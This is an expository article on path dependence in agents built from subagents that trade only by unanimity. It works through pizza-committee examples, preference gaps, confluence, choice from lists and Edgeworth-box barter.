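# Path dependence and order effects in agents that trade only by unanimity

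## Agents that trade only when every part of them agrees

In decision theory and economics, a unanimity trader is an agent made of parts with their own preferences that changes its situation only when no part objects. A committee whose members each hold a veto works this way. So does a market, since nobody has to accept a trade that leaves them worse off. Some economists describe a person with conflicting values in the same terms.

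If two such agents have the same preferences and starting point but receive the same offers in a different order, they may end in different states and stay there, each refusing to move to the other's state. This order dependence, or path dependence, comes from the rule the parts use to make joint decisions.

### The veto rule

At any moment the agent is in one state: it holds a certain pizza, say, or a certain portfolio of shares. Offers to move to another state arrive one at a time. The agent takes each offer or leaves it, and an offer it leaves is gone unless someone makes it again. Inside the agent are two or more subagents. Each subagent *i* gives every state *x* a number *u*ᵢ(*x*), its utility, which is higher for states that the subagent likes better. The agent accepts a move from *x* to *y* if and only if

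- *u*ᵢ(*y*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*x*) for every subagent *i*, and
- *u*ᵢ(*y*) > *u*ᵢ(*x*) for at least one of them.

Economists call such a move, in which someone gains and nobody loses, a Pareto improvement. A single subagent that would lose even slightly can block a move that all the others badly want. The rule is also myopic, meaning that the subagents compare the offer with what they have now and ignore offers that may come later.

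John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agents, gave a small example in 2019. A committee of two has to agree on any change to its pizza. One member wants pepperoni and does not care about mushrooms; the other wants mushrooms and does not care about pepperoni. Four pizzas are possible, and simple utilities for them look like this:

| Pizza | Pepperoni member | Mushroom member |
|---|---|---|
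| Plain cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both toppings | 1 | 1 |

As a graph, the four pizzas form a diamond, with plain cheese at the bottom, pepperoni and mushroom at the left and right corners, and the pizza with both toppings at the top. Arrows show the moves that the committee accepts. They all point upward, from cheese to each of the other three pizzas and from each corner to the top. No arrow joins the two corners. Swapping pepperoni for mushroom would take the pepperoni member from 1 to 0, so that member vetoes it. The mushroom member vetoes the opposite swap for the same reason, so the committee keeps whichever single topping it has.

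*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) describes two people who share a pizza and change it only if both strictly prefer the new one. Under this stricter rule, the committee above would refuse to go from cheese to pepperoni, because the mushroom member gains nothing. If a trade requires only that at least one member gains and none loses, the committee can add toppings one at a time.

### A gap in preference is different from a tie

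An agent that will not swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or mushroom for pepperoni, might be indifferent between them, or it might have a preference gap. The sweetening test distinguishes the two cases by adding a small bonus to the option the agent would receive. An indifferent agent will now trade, just as a person will swap a ten-dollar note for another ten-dollar note and a coin. An agent that still refuses has a preference gap.

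The test can be run on the committee if it has a purse and each member values a dollar in the purse at 0.1. Suppose the committee holds a pepperoni pizza, and someone offers to trade it for a mushroom pizza plus one dollar. The trade would take the pepperoni member from a value of 1 to 0.1, so that member vetoes it, and would keep objecting until the bonus reached ten dollars. If the committee started with the mushroom pizza, it would likewise want ten dollars to take pepperoni.

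Those two prices measure the gap. If someone who values everything on one scale needs three dollars to give up pepperoni for mushroom, they would pay up to three dollars for the opposite swap, so their two prices, $3 and −$3, sum to zero. The committee's prices sum to twenty dollars, and it won't swap in either direction for a bonus of less than ten dollars.

The example needs money because, without it, a single utility function could reproduce the committee's behaviour. The function would assign 0 to cheese, 1 to each single topping and 2 to both toppings, assuming that the agent keeps what it has when two options tie. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book on what rational preference requires, Gustafsson (2022) points out more generally that gaps and ties are hard to tell apart in practice unless gaps survive some small changes to the options, and therefore defines gaps as robust in this way.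 Gustafsson mostly tests for this robustness in the other direction, by "souring", which makes one option slightly worse and leaves it otherwise unchanged.

A single utility function cannot represent the committee's preferences when a bonus fails to settle its choice between two options. The committee prefers mushroom plus a dollar to plain mushroom, but has no preference between pepperoni and either of them. If "no preference" meant "equal utility", pepperoni would have the same utility as mushroom and as mushroom plus a dollar. Those two would then have equal utility, which contradicts the preference for the extra dollar. Wentworth and Lorell give the same argument with three toppings. Their two diners both prefer pepperoni to mushroom but disagree about where anchovy ranks, so anchovy would need the same utility as both pepperoni and mushroom, even though pepperoni must have higher utility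 than mushroom.

Philosophers know the phenomenon from hard choices. *Hard Choices Made Harder* describes someone ambivalent between a skiing trip in the Alps and a quiet trip to the beach, and takes the mark of ambivalence to be that slightly improving one trip does not settle the choice. There is also reason to expect gaps to be more common than ties. In the introduction to *Economics without Preferences*, Mandler (2025) points out that under textbook assumptions, a person is exactly indifferent between the two options in only a vanishingly small share of the pairs of bundles of goods they might face. Yet people often say they cannot choose between two films. Mandler's explanation is that most of them are unable to rank the films but call this indifference.

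### Any preferences without cycles fit some committee

Wentworth argued in 2019 that the pizza committee is one case of a general result. Suppose an agent's preferences among a finite set of states are transitive (if it prefers B to A and C to B, it prefers C to A) and contain no cycles. Then some committee using the veto rule accepts exactly the moves that the agent prefers.

One can build the committee by appointing one member for each complete ranking of the states that agrees with all the agent's preferences. If the agent prefers B to A, every member ranks B higher, so the committee approves the move from A to B. If the agent has no preference between them, at least one member ranks A higher and at least one ranks B higher, so at least one member vetoes the move in each direction.

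This usually produces far more members than needed. The order dimension of the graph is the smallest number of rankings that is enough. The name comes from a picture in which each member is one axis of a space, each state is a point, and an arrow runs from A to B exactly when B is higher on every axis. The four pizzas have order dimension two. One member ranks them, from worst to best, as cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, and both toppings, and the other reverses pepperoni and mushroom. One member isn't enough, because with a strict ranking it would always accept either the swap from pepperoni to mushroom or the swap back.

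With a third topping, the agent may need a third member. If the new topping is olives, there are six pizzas with exactly one or two toppings. Suppose the agent prefers one of these to another exactly when the first has everything on the second and something more. It therefore has no preference between olive alone and pepperoni with mushroom, so some member must rank olive alone higher. Likewise, some member must rank mushroom alone above pepperoni with olives, and some member must rank pepperoni alone above mushroom with olives.

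No member can cover two of these. A member who ranked olive above pepperoni-with-mushroom, and mushroom above pepperoni-with-olives, would have to rank olive above itself, because pepperoni-with-mushroom beats mushroom and pepperoni-with-olives beats olive. The committee therefore needs three members. The pattern continues with more toppings, and an infinite set of states may require infinitely many members.

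The result concerns only behaviour, so an agent whose choices match a committee's need not contain one. One reader of Wentworth's argument worried that it therefore gives little support to the idea that human minds consist of negotiating parts. Wentworth granted the difference between behaviour and inner structure, but conjectured that committee-like behaviour would evolve much more easily in something actually built from subagents. Neither the mathematics nor order dependence depends on that conjecture.

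### The rule matters more than the parts

Another commenter worked through variations on the pizza committee and concluded that the requirement of unanimity does most of the work, with the subagents themselves doing little. Wentworth agreed. The commenter kept the same two members, with the same tastes, and changed only what each of them could do:

- If either member can strip the pizza when its own topping is missing, a pepperoni or mushroom pizza soon turns back into plain cheese. The committee ends with cheese or with both toppings, and its starting point no longer matters.
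- If only the mushroom member can do this, the committee moves from pepperoni to cheese, then to mushroom, then to both toppings. That is a complete ranking, and a single agent could have it.
- If whoever has just got their topping loses influence, the committee moves from pepperoni to mushroom and back again. It now has a cycle.

The same conflict between an agent's parts can produce a gap in the agent's preferences, an ordinary ranking or a cycle, depending on how the parts settle it, so knowing that the parts conflict tells us very little about how the agent will behave. Wentworth added that an arrangement can follow the veto rule without looking like a committee. In a market, for example, each trader can refuse any deal that affects their own goods and does not care what happens to anyone else's.

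The rule determines whether the agent accepts a single offer, but not which offer it takes when several are available at once. Suppose the committee holds a plain cheese pizza and can swap it for either pepperoni or mushroom. Every member prefers both to plain cheese, but the members don't all prefer one to the other. Wentworth's answer was that the choice then depends on internal details that the preferences leave out. This problem doesn't arise when offers come one at a time, but whoever decides which offer comes first is in effect making the choice.

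### Two forms of offer

An offer of "whatever you hold for X" lets the agent trade its current state for X, while an offer of "Y for X" is open only if the agent currently holds Y. Wentworth and Lorell build their pizza example on "whatever you hold for X" and treat "Y for X" as a complication. Gustafsson uses "Y for X" throughout.

The form of the offers affects what order dependence can prove about an agent's preferences. Suppose one person with an ordinary ranking starts with cheese, and prefers pepperoni to cheese and both toppings to pepperoni. If the offers are "whatever you hold for pepperoni" and "whatever you hold for both toppings", this person ends with both toppings in either order. If the offers are instead "cheese for pepperoni" and "pepperoni for both toppings", the person ends with both toppings when the offers come in that order. In the opposite order, the person has no pepperoni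 to trade when the first offer comes, so they can accept only the second and end with pepperoni. Order matters here even though nobody has a veto and the ranking has no gap. Offers of the form "whatever you hold for X" remove this source of order effects, so any that remain (ties aside) come from the agent's own preferences.

The myopic rule can also work badly when there are "Y for X" offers. If many people are offering sausage pizza for mushroom, as in a case that Wentworth and Lorell describe, an agent can benefit from accepting a mushroom pizza it does not much like and then trading it for sausage. A subagent that judged a state partly by what it leads to might approve a trade that the plain veto rule would block.

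### An older idea in economics, and the dispute about it

Economists described a version of this agent well before the pizza committee example. Bewley (1986), in *Knightian Decision Theory*, dropped the usual assumption that a person can rank any two options and supposed instead that people leave the status quo only for something they prefer. In this theory, the conflicting parts are probability estimates. Someone unsure how likely events are works with a set of estimates, and prefers one option to another only if it is better under all of them.

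Mandler's version applies to goods of any kind. Mandler imagines a person with several reasonable ways of valuing things, who approves a change only if it is an improvement under all of them. The person only needs to check the valuation that rates the change lowest. This person asks for more to give something up than they would pay to get it, which is the pattern in the committee's two ten-dollar prices. Mandler reports the same pattern on a large scale in environmental surveys, where people consistently rate the harm from a little more pollution far above the benefit of a little less.

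That evidence is consistent with incomplete preferences, but other explanations fit it too. Behavioural economists usually explain such findings by assuming that preferences change with what a person owns, or that losses hurt more than equal gains please. In *Status quo maintenance reconsidered* (2004), Mandler objected that if preferences shift with ownership, it is impossible to say whether a decision left someone better or worse off, and showed that unchanging but incomplete preferences could explain the same behaviour. *Choices without preferences* (2025), published in *Psychological Review*, extends this idea to psychology and explains people's attachment to what they own as a result of acting cautiously on incomplete preferences.

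Much of the dispute over whether such caution is sensible concerns money pumps. A money pump is a series of trades, each accepted by the agent, that leaves it with what it had at the start minus some money. Philosophers use money pumps to argue that certain preferences are irrational because nobody should knowingly pay for what they could have kept for free.

Gustafsson opens with a professor who has three possible contracts and prefers the second to the third, the third to the first, and the first to the second. The dean charges twenty dollars for each switch, and after three switches the professor is back to the original contract with sixty dollars less.

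In a later chapter, *The Rationality of Choice* (2025), Mandler argues that people who cannot rank their options can protect themselves from harm by keeping the status quo. Wentworth once held a similar view of the committee but has since given it up. Their disagreement leaves three questions about agents that trade only by unanimity. Is it irrational to reach an outcome merely because of the order of the offers? Can an outsider who understands the agent exploit it? Is order dependence just another form of the professor's problem, cyclic preference?

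## How the order of offers decides where the agent ends

The two diners in *Why Not Subagents?*, David and John, start with a plain cheese pizza and receive offers of the form "whatever you hold for X". Their utilities are:

| Pizza | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Neither John nor David values any two pizzas equally, so requiring both to gain from a trade allows the same trades as requiring one to gain and neither to lose. The pair will trade cheese for any other pizza, mushroom for pepperoni, and any other pizza for sausage. It refuses to trade anchovy for mushroom or pepperoni because David would lose, and it refuses the reverse trades because John would lose.

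### Six orders and two end states

Suppose someone offers mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy once each and nobody offers sausage. The three offers can come in six orders:

| Order of offers | Pizza held after each offer |
|---|---|
| Mushroom, pepperoni, anchovy | Mushroom, pepperoni, pepperoni |
| Mushroom, anchovy, pepperoni | Mushroom, mushroom, pepperoni |
| Pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy | Pepperoni, pepperoni, pepperoni |
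| Pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom | Pepperoni, pepperoni, pepperoni |
| Anchovy, mushroom, pepperoni | Anchovy, anchovy, anchovy |
| Anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom | Anchovy, anchovy, anchovy |

Four orders end at pepperoni and two at anchovy. The first offer decides the outcome each time, since the pair will accept any topping in place of cheese. If anchovy comes first, David has a utility of 3 and vetoes both other toppings. If mushroom comes first, John has a utility of 2 and vetoes anchovy, which would leave him with 1. The pair then moves to pepperoni whenever it is offered.

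Pepperoni is the more common result only because the pair will trade mushroom for it. The pair does not prefer pepperoni to anchovy, and if nobody offered mushroom, it would end with pepperoni in one of the two possible orders and anchovy in the other.

Each trade raises at least one diner's utility and lowers nobody's, so each diner has grounds to veto at least as many offers as before. While the pair holds cheese, it can still end at pepperoni or anchovy. Once it holds mushroom, it can only end at pepperoni, and no later offer can make anchovy reachable again.

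Adding sausage to the list removes the effect. In all 24 possible orders, the pair accepts sausage when it comes and refuses everything afterwards. The order still affects the number of trades, which is one if sausage comes first and three if the offers come as mushroom, pepperoni, sausage. If every trade carried a fee, David and John would care about that difference.

### One pass through the offers

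The same reasoning works for any finite list of "whatever you hold for X" offers, provided that the agent's preferences are transitive and it never prefers an option to itself. The veto rule always produces preferences like this. Call an option on the list an improvement if the agent prefers it to its starting state, and call an improvement undominated if the agent prefers nothing else on the list to it. If the list contains no improvements, the agent stays where it is. Otherwise, when someone makes each offer once:

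- The agent always ends at an undominated improvement.
- The agent can end at any undominated improvement, and will do so if that offer comes first.
- The agent ends at the same place in every order if and only if it prefers one improvement to all the others.

The agent cannot end at a dominated option. Let *e* be its final holding. The agent accepts the first improvement it is offered, so it makes at least one trade, and by transitivity it prefers *e* to everything it held earlier. Suppose it preferred some other option *y* on the list to *e*. When *y* was offered, the agent held either *e* or something worse, so it would have accepted *y*. From then on it would have held *y* or something it preferred to *y*, so *e* would be *y* or better than *y*, which contradicts the assumption that *y* is better than *e*.

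The agent will end at a particular undominated improvement if that option is offered first. It accepts the offer because it prefers the option to its starting state, then refuses every later offer because nothing else on the list is better.

If there are two undominated improvements, the end state is not unique, because it depends on which of them is first on the list. If there is only one, we can start from any other improvement and keep moving to one the agent prefers. Because the list is finite and the preferences have no cycles, this sequence must end, and it can end only at the undominated improvement. By transitivity, the agent prefers that improvement to the one where the sequence began.

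Repeating the offers changes nothing, because after one pass the agent would refuse every option on the list. The length of the list and the strength of any subagent's preferences don't matter either. The theorem fails for offers tied to a specific holding. Under the theorem, two options that every subagent values equally are also separate end states, though nobody has reason to care which of them the agent gets.

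There can be as many end states as there are offers. For example, a committee of ten starts with a cheese pizza. Each member wants a different topping and does not care about the other nine. The committee is offered ten pizzas, each with a different one of these toppings. It accepts the first, because one member gains and nobody loses, and that member then vetoes the rest. Any of the ten pizzas can therefore be the end state, depending on which is offered first. If the offers also included a pizza with all ten toppings, the committee would always end with that one.

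### Offers that never come

An agent may also end where it does because a better offer never arrived. David and John will keep a mushroom pizza if nobody offers them pepperoni or sausage, but so would John alone. Order dependence is narrower. One can test for it by making the same offers from the same start in different orders and checking whether the end state changes.

Both effects appear in Wentworth and Lorell's version of the example, in which David and John receive three offers chosen at random. If each offer is equally likely to be any of the five pizzas, and repeats are possible, there are 125 equally likely sequences. Of these, 61 leave them with sausage, 29 with pepperoni, 21 with anchovy, 13 with mushroom and one with cheese.

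Reordering the three offers can change the end state in only 30 of the 125 sequences, those that include anchovy and at least one of mushroom and pepperoni, but no sausage. In the other 95, the result depends only on which offers came. Most of the luck in this version of the example is therefore in which offers arrive, and an outsider who saw only the spread of results would overestimate how much the order of offers mattered.

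When there is a deadline, the order of offers can also decide which offers the agent receives. Suppose all four toppings are to be offered in random order, but the kitchen closes after two offers. Of the 24 orders, 12 now end at sausage, six at pepperoni, four at anchovy and two at mushroom. David alone would end at sausage in 12 orders, anchovy in eight and pepperoni in four, even though he can rank every pizza and so has no preference gaps. His end state varies because different orders give him different offers before the kitchen closes. The theorem applies only when every offer arrives, so a change in the end state points to a gap or a tie only in that case.

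### Confluence and Newman's lemma

Computer scientists study the same kind of problem in rewriting systems, which are sets of objects with arrows between them, where each arrow is a permitted step. Simplifying arithmetic is an example. Working out (11 + 9) × (2 + 4) gives 120 whichever bracket one starts with. An object with no arrow leading out of it is a normal form, which corresponds to an end state. A system is terminating if no sequence of steps goes on forever, and confluent if any two routes from the same object can be continued until they meet. In a system with both properties, every object leads to exactly one normal form.

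For David and John, the objects are pizzas and the arrows are the trades they accept, with every offer staying open. This system terminates because each trade raises the sum of their utilities and there are finitely many pizzas. But without sausage, it is not confluent. One arrow leads from cheese to anchovy, where the pair stops, and another leads from cheese to mushroom, from which they can trade only for pepperoni. The two routes never meet, so where the pair stops depends on which trade they make first.

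Checking for confluence directly would mean comparing every pair of routes, however long. The mathematician Max Newman proved in 1942 that a terminating system is confluent if it is locally confluent, meaning that whenever one object has arrows to two others, both can reach some common object. Because of this result, known as Newman's lemma, only single steps need to be checked in a terminating system.

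Local confluence requires that whenever a unanimity trader would accept either of two offers, further trades can bring it to the same state whichever one it accepts. The four-pizza committee meets this condition because it can move from either pepperoni or mushroom to the pizza with both toppings. But if nobody offers that pizza, the committee stays with whichever single topping it accepted first.

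The lemma requires that trading always terminates. Suppose an agent would trade *b* for *a* or *c*, and *c* for *b* or *d*, but would never give up *a* or *d*. Whenever two different trades are possible from the same option, the agent can still reach a common option after either one. For instance, after trading *b* for *c* instead of *a*, it can return to *b* and then trade for *a*. But an agent that starts at *b* can end at either *a* or *d*. A unanimity trader cannot behave like this, because swapping *b* for *c* and then *c* for *b* would have to raise the total utility each time, even though the agent ends up back at *b*.

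Newman's lemma saves no work when offers take the form "whatever you hold for X". If the agent would trade cheese for mushroom and then mushroom for pepperoni, transitivity ensures that it would also trade cheese directly for pepperoni, so a single trade can replace any sequence of trades. Local confluence at the starting state is then equivalent to the theorem's condition that the agent prefers one improvement to all the others. The lemma is more useful when offers are tied to a specific holding, because the agent may be able to reach some states only through several trades.

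### Choosing from a list

Economists have separately studied choosers who meet their options one at a time. In *A model of choice from lists*, Rubinstein and Salant (2006) model choice from an ordered list instead of from a set, the usual starting point of choice theory. In one procedure they describe, successive choice, the chooser stores the first item, compares it with the next, keeps one of the two, and continues this way to the end of the list. A unanimity trader follows this procedure with its starting state as the first item, and replaces the stored item only when the new one is a Pareto improvement.

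Rubinstein and Salant, who had human choosers in mind, mention two familiar reasons why order affects people. People examine the first items in a list more attentively, and they remember the last ones more vividly. Neither applies to David and John, who consider each pizza fully when it comes and need to remember only which pizza they are holding.

Offering an option earlier can help it become these agents' final choice but never prevents it from being chosen. If some order leads to pepperoni, moving pepperoni earlier in that order will still lead to pepperoni. The pair prefers pepperoni to everything it held before, so it would also have accepted pepperoni sooner, and nothing else on the list would have displaced it. If people choose an option more often when it comes late in a list, preference gaps handled by the veto rule cannot explain this.

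Early items have an advantage because a veto keeps the status quo when there is a gap. Settling those comparisons at random would instead favour late items. Yildiz (2016), in *List-rationalizable choice*, gives an example with a Debussy suite and two recordings of a Beethoven symphony, in which the chooser is equally likely to pick either item in any comparison. If the Debussy comes last, the chooser picks it half the time and each Beethoven recording a quarter of the time, because the last item has to survive only one comparison.

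### Gaps do more than break ties

The main condition in Rubinstein and Salant's paper is partition independence, which requires that splitting any list in two, choosing from each part and then choosing between the two winners always gives the same result as choosing from the whole list. Rubinstein and Salant proved that choosers satisfy this condition only if they have a complete ranking, possibly with ties, and use the order of the list only to pick the first or the last item among those tied for best.

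David and John fail this condition. Offered mushroom, anchovy and pepperoni in that order, they start with mushroom, refuse anchovy and accept pepperoni. If the list is split after mushroom, they first choose between anchovy and pepperoni and keep anchovy, then choose between mushroom and anchovy and keep mushroom. They end up with mushroom even though both prefer pepperoni. The one-pass theorem does not rule this out, because they rejected pepperoni when they held anchovy and never compared it with mushroom.

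Rubinstein and Salant also showed that partition independence is equivalent to the condition that removing an unchosen item never changes the choice. David and John don't end with mushroom, but removing it from the same list makes them keep anchovy instead of ending with pepperoni. When mushroom is on the list, they hold it first, which gives John a reason to veto anchovy.

When the three toppings are offered in random order, David and John end with pepperoni two-thirds of the time. Without mushroom, they end with it only half the time. Rubinstein and Salant proved that for choosers who satisfy partition independence, removing options from the menu never makes a remaining option less likely to be chosen. An observer who sees only how often the pair picks each topping, and not the order of the offers, can therefore tell that its choices do not come from a ranking with ties.

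### Conflict or inertia

Order dependence does not establish that an agent contains conflicting values. One version of successive choice in Rubinstein and Salant's paper has a single utility function and a bonus for whatever the chooser already has. The chooser replaces *y* with *x* only if

*u*(*x*) > *u*(*y*) + *s*(*y*),

where *s*(*y*) is the bonus for holding *y*.

Suppose one person rates cheese at 0, mushroom at 6, anchovy at 9, pepperoni at 12 and sausage at 20, and switches only for a gain of more than five points. This person accepts and refuses the same trades as David and John. The person gives up mushroom for pepperoni, a gain of six, but won't give up anchovy for pepperoni, a gain of three. Like David and John, the person ends at pepperoni in four orders of offers and at anchovy in two.

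The result should be judged differently in the two cases. On their own scale, this person loses three points by ending with anchovy instead of pepperoni, and the loss is due to inertia. For David and John, neither pizza is better overall, because anchovy leaves David one point better off and John two points worse off. An observer can't tell from the trades alone which description is correct.

Some committees, though, behave in a way that inertia cannot reproduce. Suppose a committee has two members, one who wants as much pepperoni as possible and one who wants as much mushroom as possible, and each pizza has a little or a lot of one of these toppings. The committee will trade a little of either topping for a lot of the same one, but it will veto any change of topping.

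Now suppose a single person with inertia accepted the same two upgrades. This person replaces a light pizza only if the new pizza's rating exceeds a threshold, which is the light pizza's rating plus its bonus. If light mushroom has the higher threshold, heavy mushroom exceeds both thresholds, so the person would also trade light pepperoni for heavy mushroom. If light pepperoni has the higher threshold, the person would likewise trade light mushroom for heavy pepperoni. If the thresholds are equal, the person would accept either trade. The person must therefore accept at least one trade that the committee would veto.

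### What an observer can recover

*Sequential Choice with Incomplete Preferences* (Mu, 2021) contains the economic model closest to a unanimity trader. Mu's chooser goes through a list, comparing the status quo with the next item, and keeps the status quo whenever preferences do not rank the two. Mu characterizes all the choice functions that this procedure can produce, and all the preferences that could explain a given set of choices. An earlier version, *Amendment Voting with Incomplete Preferences* (Mu, 2019), presents the procedure as a voting rule. Legislatures in the United States, the United Kingdom, Finland and Switzerland use amendment voting, in which each vote sets the surviving proposal against the next one on the agenda.

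If an observer can see the order of every list and try all possible orders, it is easy to say which patterns of choice a unanimity trader can produce. They are the patterns that meet these conditions:

- When a list gains one more item at the end, the new choice is whatever the agent would choose from a two-item list of its old choice followed by the new item.
- The agent never switches from *x* to *y* when *y* comes second and from *y* to *x* when *x* comes second.
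- If the agent switches from *x* to *y* and from *y* to *z*, it also switches from *x* to *z*.

The first condition means that the agent chooses successively. *A theory of iterative choice in lists* (Guney 2014) gives axioms for such choice when the order of every list is observable. The other two conditions mean that the agent's switches form a transitive preference without cycles. By Wentworth's result, some committee whose members each have a veto then makes the same choices.

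Such an observer can also recover the whole preference by offering every pair in both orders. If the agent switches in one of the orders, it prefers the item it switches to. If it keeps the first item in both orders, it has no preference between them. The observer cannot tell from the pair alone whether this is a gap or a tie. Mandler (2009), in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, showed that one-shot choices can never distinguish the two, but that sequences of trades can. An agent that trades freely among options it is indifferent between never ends up worse off. If David and John traded as freely across their gaps, they could go from pepperoni to anchovy and from anchovy to mushroom, and end with a pizza that both like less than pepperoni.

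An observer learns less if the offers always come in the same order, even after seeing what the agent chooses from every subset of the list. Successive choice only tests whether the agent prefers a later item to an earlier one, so it never reveals a preference for an earlier item. Suppose the order is always pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy. David and John then keep whichever topping comes first on the menu. Seven preferences fit these choices, from no preference between any two toppings to a complete ranking with pepperoni at the top and anchovy at the bottom.

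With the order mushroom, anchovy, pepperoni, the observer can recover all of the pair's preferences. The pair gives up mushroom for pepperoni, but it keeps mushroom when offered anchovy and keeps anchovy when offered pepperoni. If it preferred anchovy to pepperoni, it would also prefer anchovy to mushroom and would have traded mushroom for anchovy. If it preferred mushroom to anchovy, it would also prefer pepperoni to anchovy and would have traded anchovy for pepperoni. It therefore has no preference between anchovy and either of the others. These cannot both be ties, because then the pair would not prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

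The problem is harder when the order is fixed but hidden. Yildiz studies choosers who always follow one list that outsiders cannot see, and who may compare pairs of items in any way, including in a circle. If David and John secretly follow the order mushroom, anchovy, pepperoni, an outsider sees them choose mushroom over anchovy, anchovy over pepperoni, and pepperoni over mushroom. These choices look like a cyclic preference, although David and John would never trade in a circle.

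*Choice by sequential procedures* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2013) opens with an example of the same pattern. The chooser discards options by comparing them in pairs, and the order of the pairs is called a route. In the pizza example, when pepperoni, mushroom and anchovy are all on the menu, the chooser ends up with pepperoni only if the route compares mushroom with anchovy first. The paper proves that a chooser has a complete strict ranking if and only if, for each menu, every route leads to the same choice.

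The outsider can infer part of the hidden list from David and John's choices. They choose pepperoni when all three toppings are available, but anchovy when the only options are pepperoni and anchovy. Mushroom must therefore have eliminated anchovy before pepperoni's turn, so pepperoni came last. Yildiz proved that choices fit some hidden list if and only if such inferences about which item must come after which never form a cycle. Any part of the order that these inferences leave open can't be determined from the choices, which here means the outsider can't tell whether mushroom or anchovy came first.

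An outsider who also knows that the pair's preferences are transitive can work out whether mushroom or anchovy came first. If anchovy had come first, the pair must have switched from it to mushroom, which means it prefers mushroom to anchovy. Since it also prefers pepperoni to mushroom, it would have to prefer pepperoni to anchovy. But it keeps anchovy when those are the only two toppings on the menu, so mushroom must have come first. The outsider has now worked out both the hidden order and the gaps in the pair's preferences from four choices.

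## Two traders, one starting point and many possible allocations

David and John had only five pizzas to choose from, so they had only a few possible end states. Goods such as flour and oil can be divided as finely as traders like, so traders can share them in infinitely many ways, and a single starting point usually leads to infinitely many possible end states. The unanimity trader is now a pair of traders, each a subagent, and its state is an allocation, a list of how much of each good each trader holds. The veto rule is the same as before.

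### The Edgeworth box and the contract curve

Economists draw the allocations between two traders as points in a rectangle called an Edgeworth box, after Francis Ysidro Edgeworth, who studied barter in the 1880s. The box's width is the total amount of one good, and its height is the total amount of the other. A point's horizontal and vertical distances from the bottom-left corner show Trader 1's holdings of the two goods, and its distances from the top-right corner show Trader 2's. A trade moves the point but leaves the box unchanged, because one trader receives whatever the other gives up.

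Two indifference curves run through each point, one for each trader. Each curve joins the allocations that its trader likes equally well. Where the curves cross, they enclose a lens-shaped region of allocations that both traders prefer, so a trade is possible. Trading stops where the curves only touch, because there is no such region.

*Exchanging Goods Using Valuable Money* (2015) defines the contract curve as the points where the two traders' indifference curves touch, and adds that some authors reserve the name for those points that are also better for both traders than their initial position. In the wider sense, the pair's possible end states are the part of the contract curve within the lens around their starting point.

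### Two trades, either of which is final

Suppose that each trader's utility is *x* × *y*, where *x* and *y* are the amounts they hold of two goods. Trader 1 starts with 3.6 units of the first good and 0.4 of the second, and Trader 2 starts with 0.4 of the first and 3.6 of the second. They will receive two offers. In one, Trader 1 gives 0.9 units of the first good for 2.3 of the second. In the other, Trader 1 gives 2.3 units of the first good for 0.9 of the second.

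| | Trader 1's holdings | Trader 1's utility | Trader 2's holdings | Trader 2's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (3.6, 0.4) | 1.44 | (0.4, 3.6) | 1.44 |
| After giving 0.9 for 2.3 | (2.7, 2.7) | 7.29 | (1.3, 1.3) | 1.69 |
| After giving 2.3 for 0.9 | (1.3, 1.3) | 1.69 | (2.7, 2.7) | 7.29 |

Either trade makes both traders better off, so they accept whichever is offered first and then refuse the other. Making both trades would swap their starting holdings, leaving Trader 1 with (0.4, 3.6) and Trader 2 with (3.6, 0.4), and return both to a utility of 1.44.

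The pair will also refuse every other trade. For a given total number of units, *x* × *y* is largest when the two amounts are equal. A trader who holds equal amounts therefore loses from any trade that does not increase their total. The two traders have eight units between them, so their totals cannot both increase.

Every allocation in which each trader holds equal amounts of the two goods is thus an end state if the pair reaches it, and no other allocation is. There are four units of each good, so if Trader 1 has more *x* than *y*, Trader 2 has more *y* than *x*, and both would gain if Trader 1 swapped a little *x* for the same amount of Trader 2's *y*. The contract curve is therefore the diagonal of the box.

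The order would matter even if the offers took a different form. If someone proposed the two final allocations directly, as "whatever you hold for X" offers, the pair would still accept the first and refuse the second, because the second would take one trader from 7.29 to 1.69.

### The full range of end states

Let *t* be the amount of each good that Trader 1 holds at the end, which leaves Trader 2 with 4 − *t* of each. Neither trader will accept less than their starting utility, so

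- *t*² ≥ 1.44, which means that *t* is at least 1.2, and
- (4 − *t*)² ≥ 1.44, which means that *t* is at most 2.8.

A single trade can take the pair to any value of *t* in this range. Trader 1 gives 3.6 − *t* units of *x* and receives *t* − 0.4 units of *y*. At *t* = 1.2, Trader 1 gives 2.4 units of *x* for 0.8 units of *y*, and Trader 2 gets the whole benefit. At *t* = 2.8, Trader 1 gives 0.8 units of *x* for 2.4 units of *y*, and Trader 2 gains nothing. Each trader's final utility can therefore be anything from 1.44 to 7.84.

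In textbook theory, the outcome is one point in this range, the competitive equilibrium. Everyone trades at a single price, at which people want to buy exactly as much of each good as others want to sell. A trader with utility *x* × *y* always wants to spend half the value of their holdings on each good. If one unit of *x* costs one unit of *y*, each trader's holdings are worth four units, so each wants two units of each good. They can get these by swapping 1.6 units of *x* for 1.6 units of *y*. At a price of *p* units of *y* per unit of *x*, the two traders together want 2 + 2/*p* units of *x*, which equals the four available only when *p* is 1.

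The competitive equilibrium at (2, 2) gives both traders a utility of 4, but nothing in the veto rule leads them to it. Moving along the diagonal always helps one trader and hurts the other, so if they first reach the diagonal anywhere else on it, one of them will veto a move to (2, 2).

### Trading before anyone knows the price

Alfred Marshall described this problem in *Principles of Economics*, first published in 1890, using two people who barter apples for nuts. *Marshall vs. Walras on Equilibrium and Disequilibrium* (Donzelli, 2011) sets out the three paths Marshall worked through, in which the exchange rate stays constant, rises or falls. Each path ends when no terms for a further trade would suit both people. Marshall thought the constant rate could with some justification be called the true equilibrium, but he saw no reason to expect the traders to find it and called the usual result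 "an accidental equilibrium".

Léon Walras, Marshall's contemporary, avoided the problem by assuming that nobody trades until prices have adjusted to match supply with demand. Economists call this adjustment tâtonnement. Uzawa (1989) contrasts it with barter in *On the stability of Edgeworth's barter process*, a reprint of a 1962 paper. The result of Walras's process depends only on what people hold at the start, whereas Edgeworth had shown with a diagram that the result of barter also depends on the path of trades.

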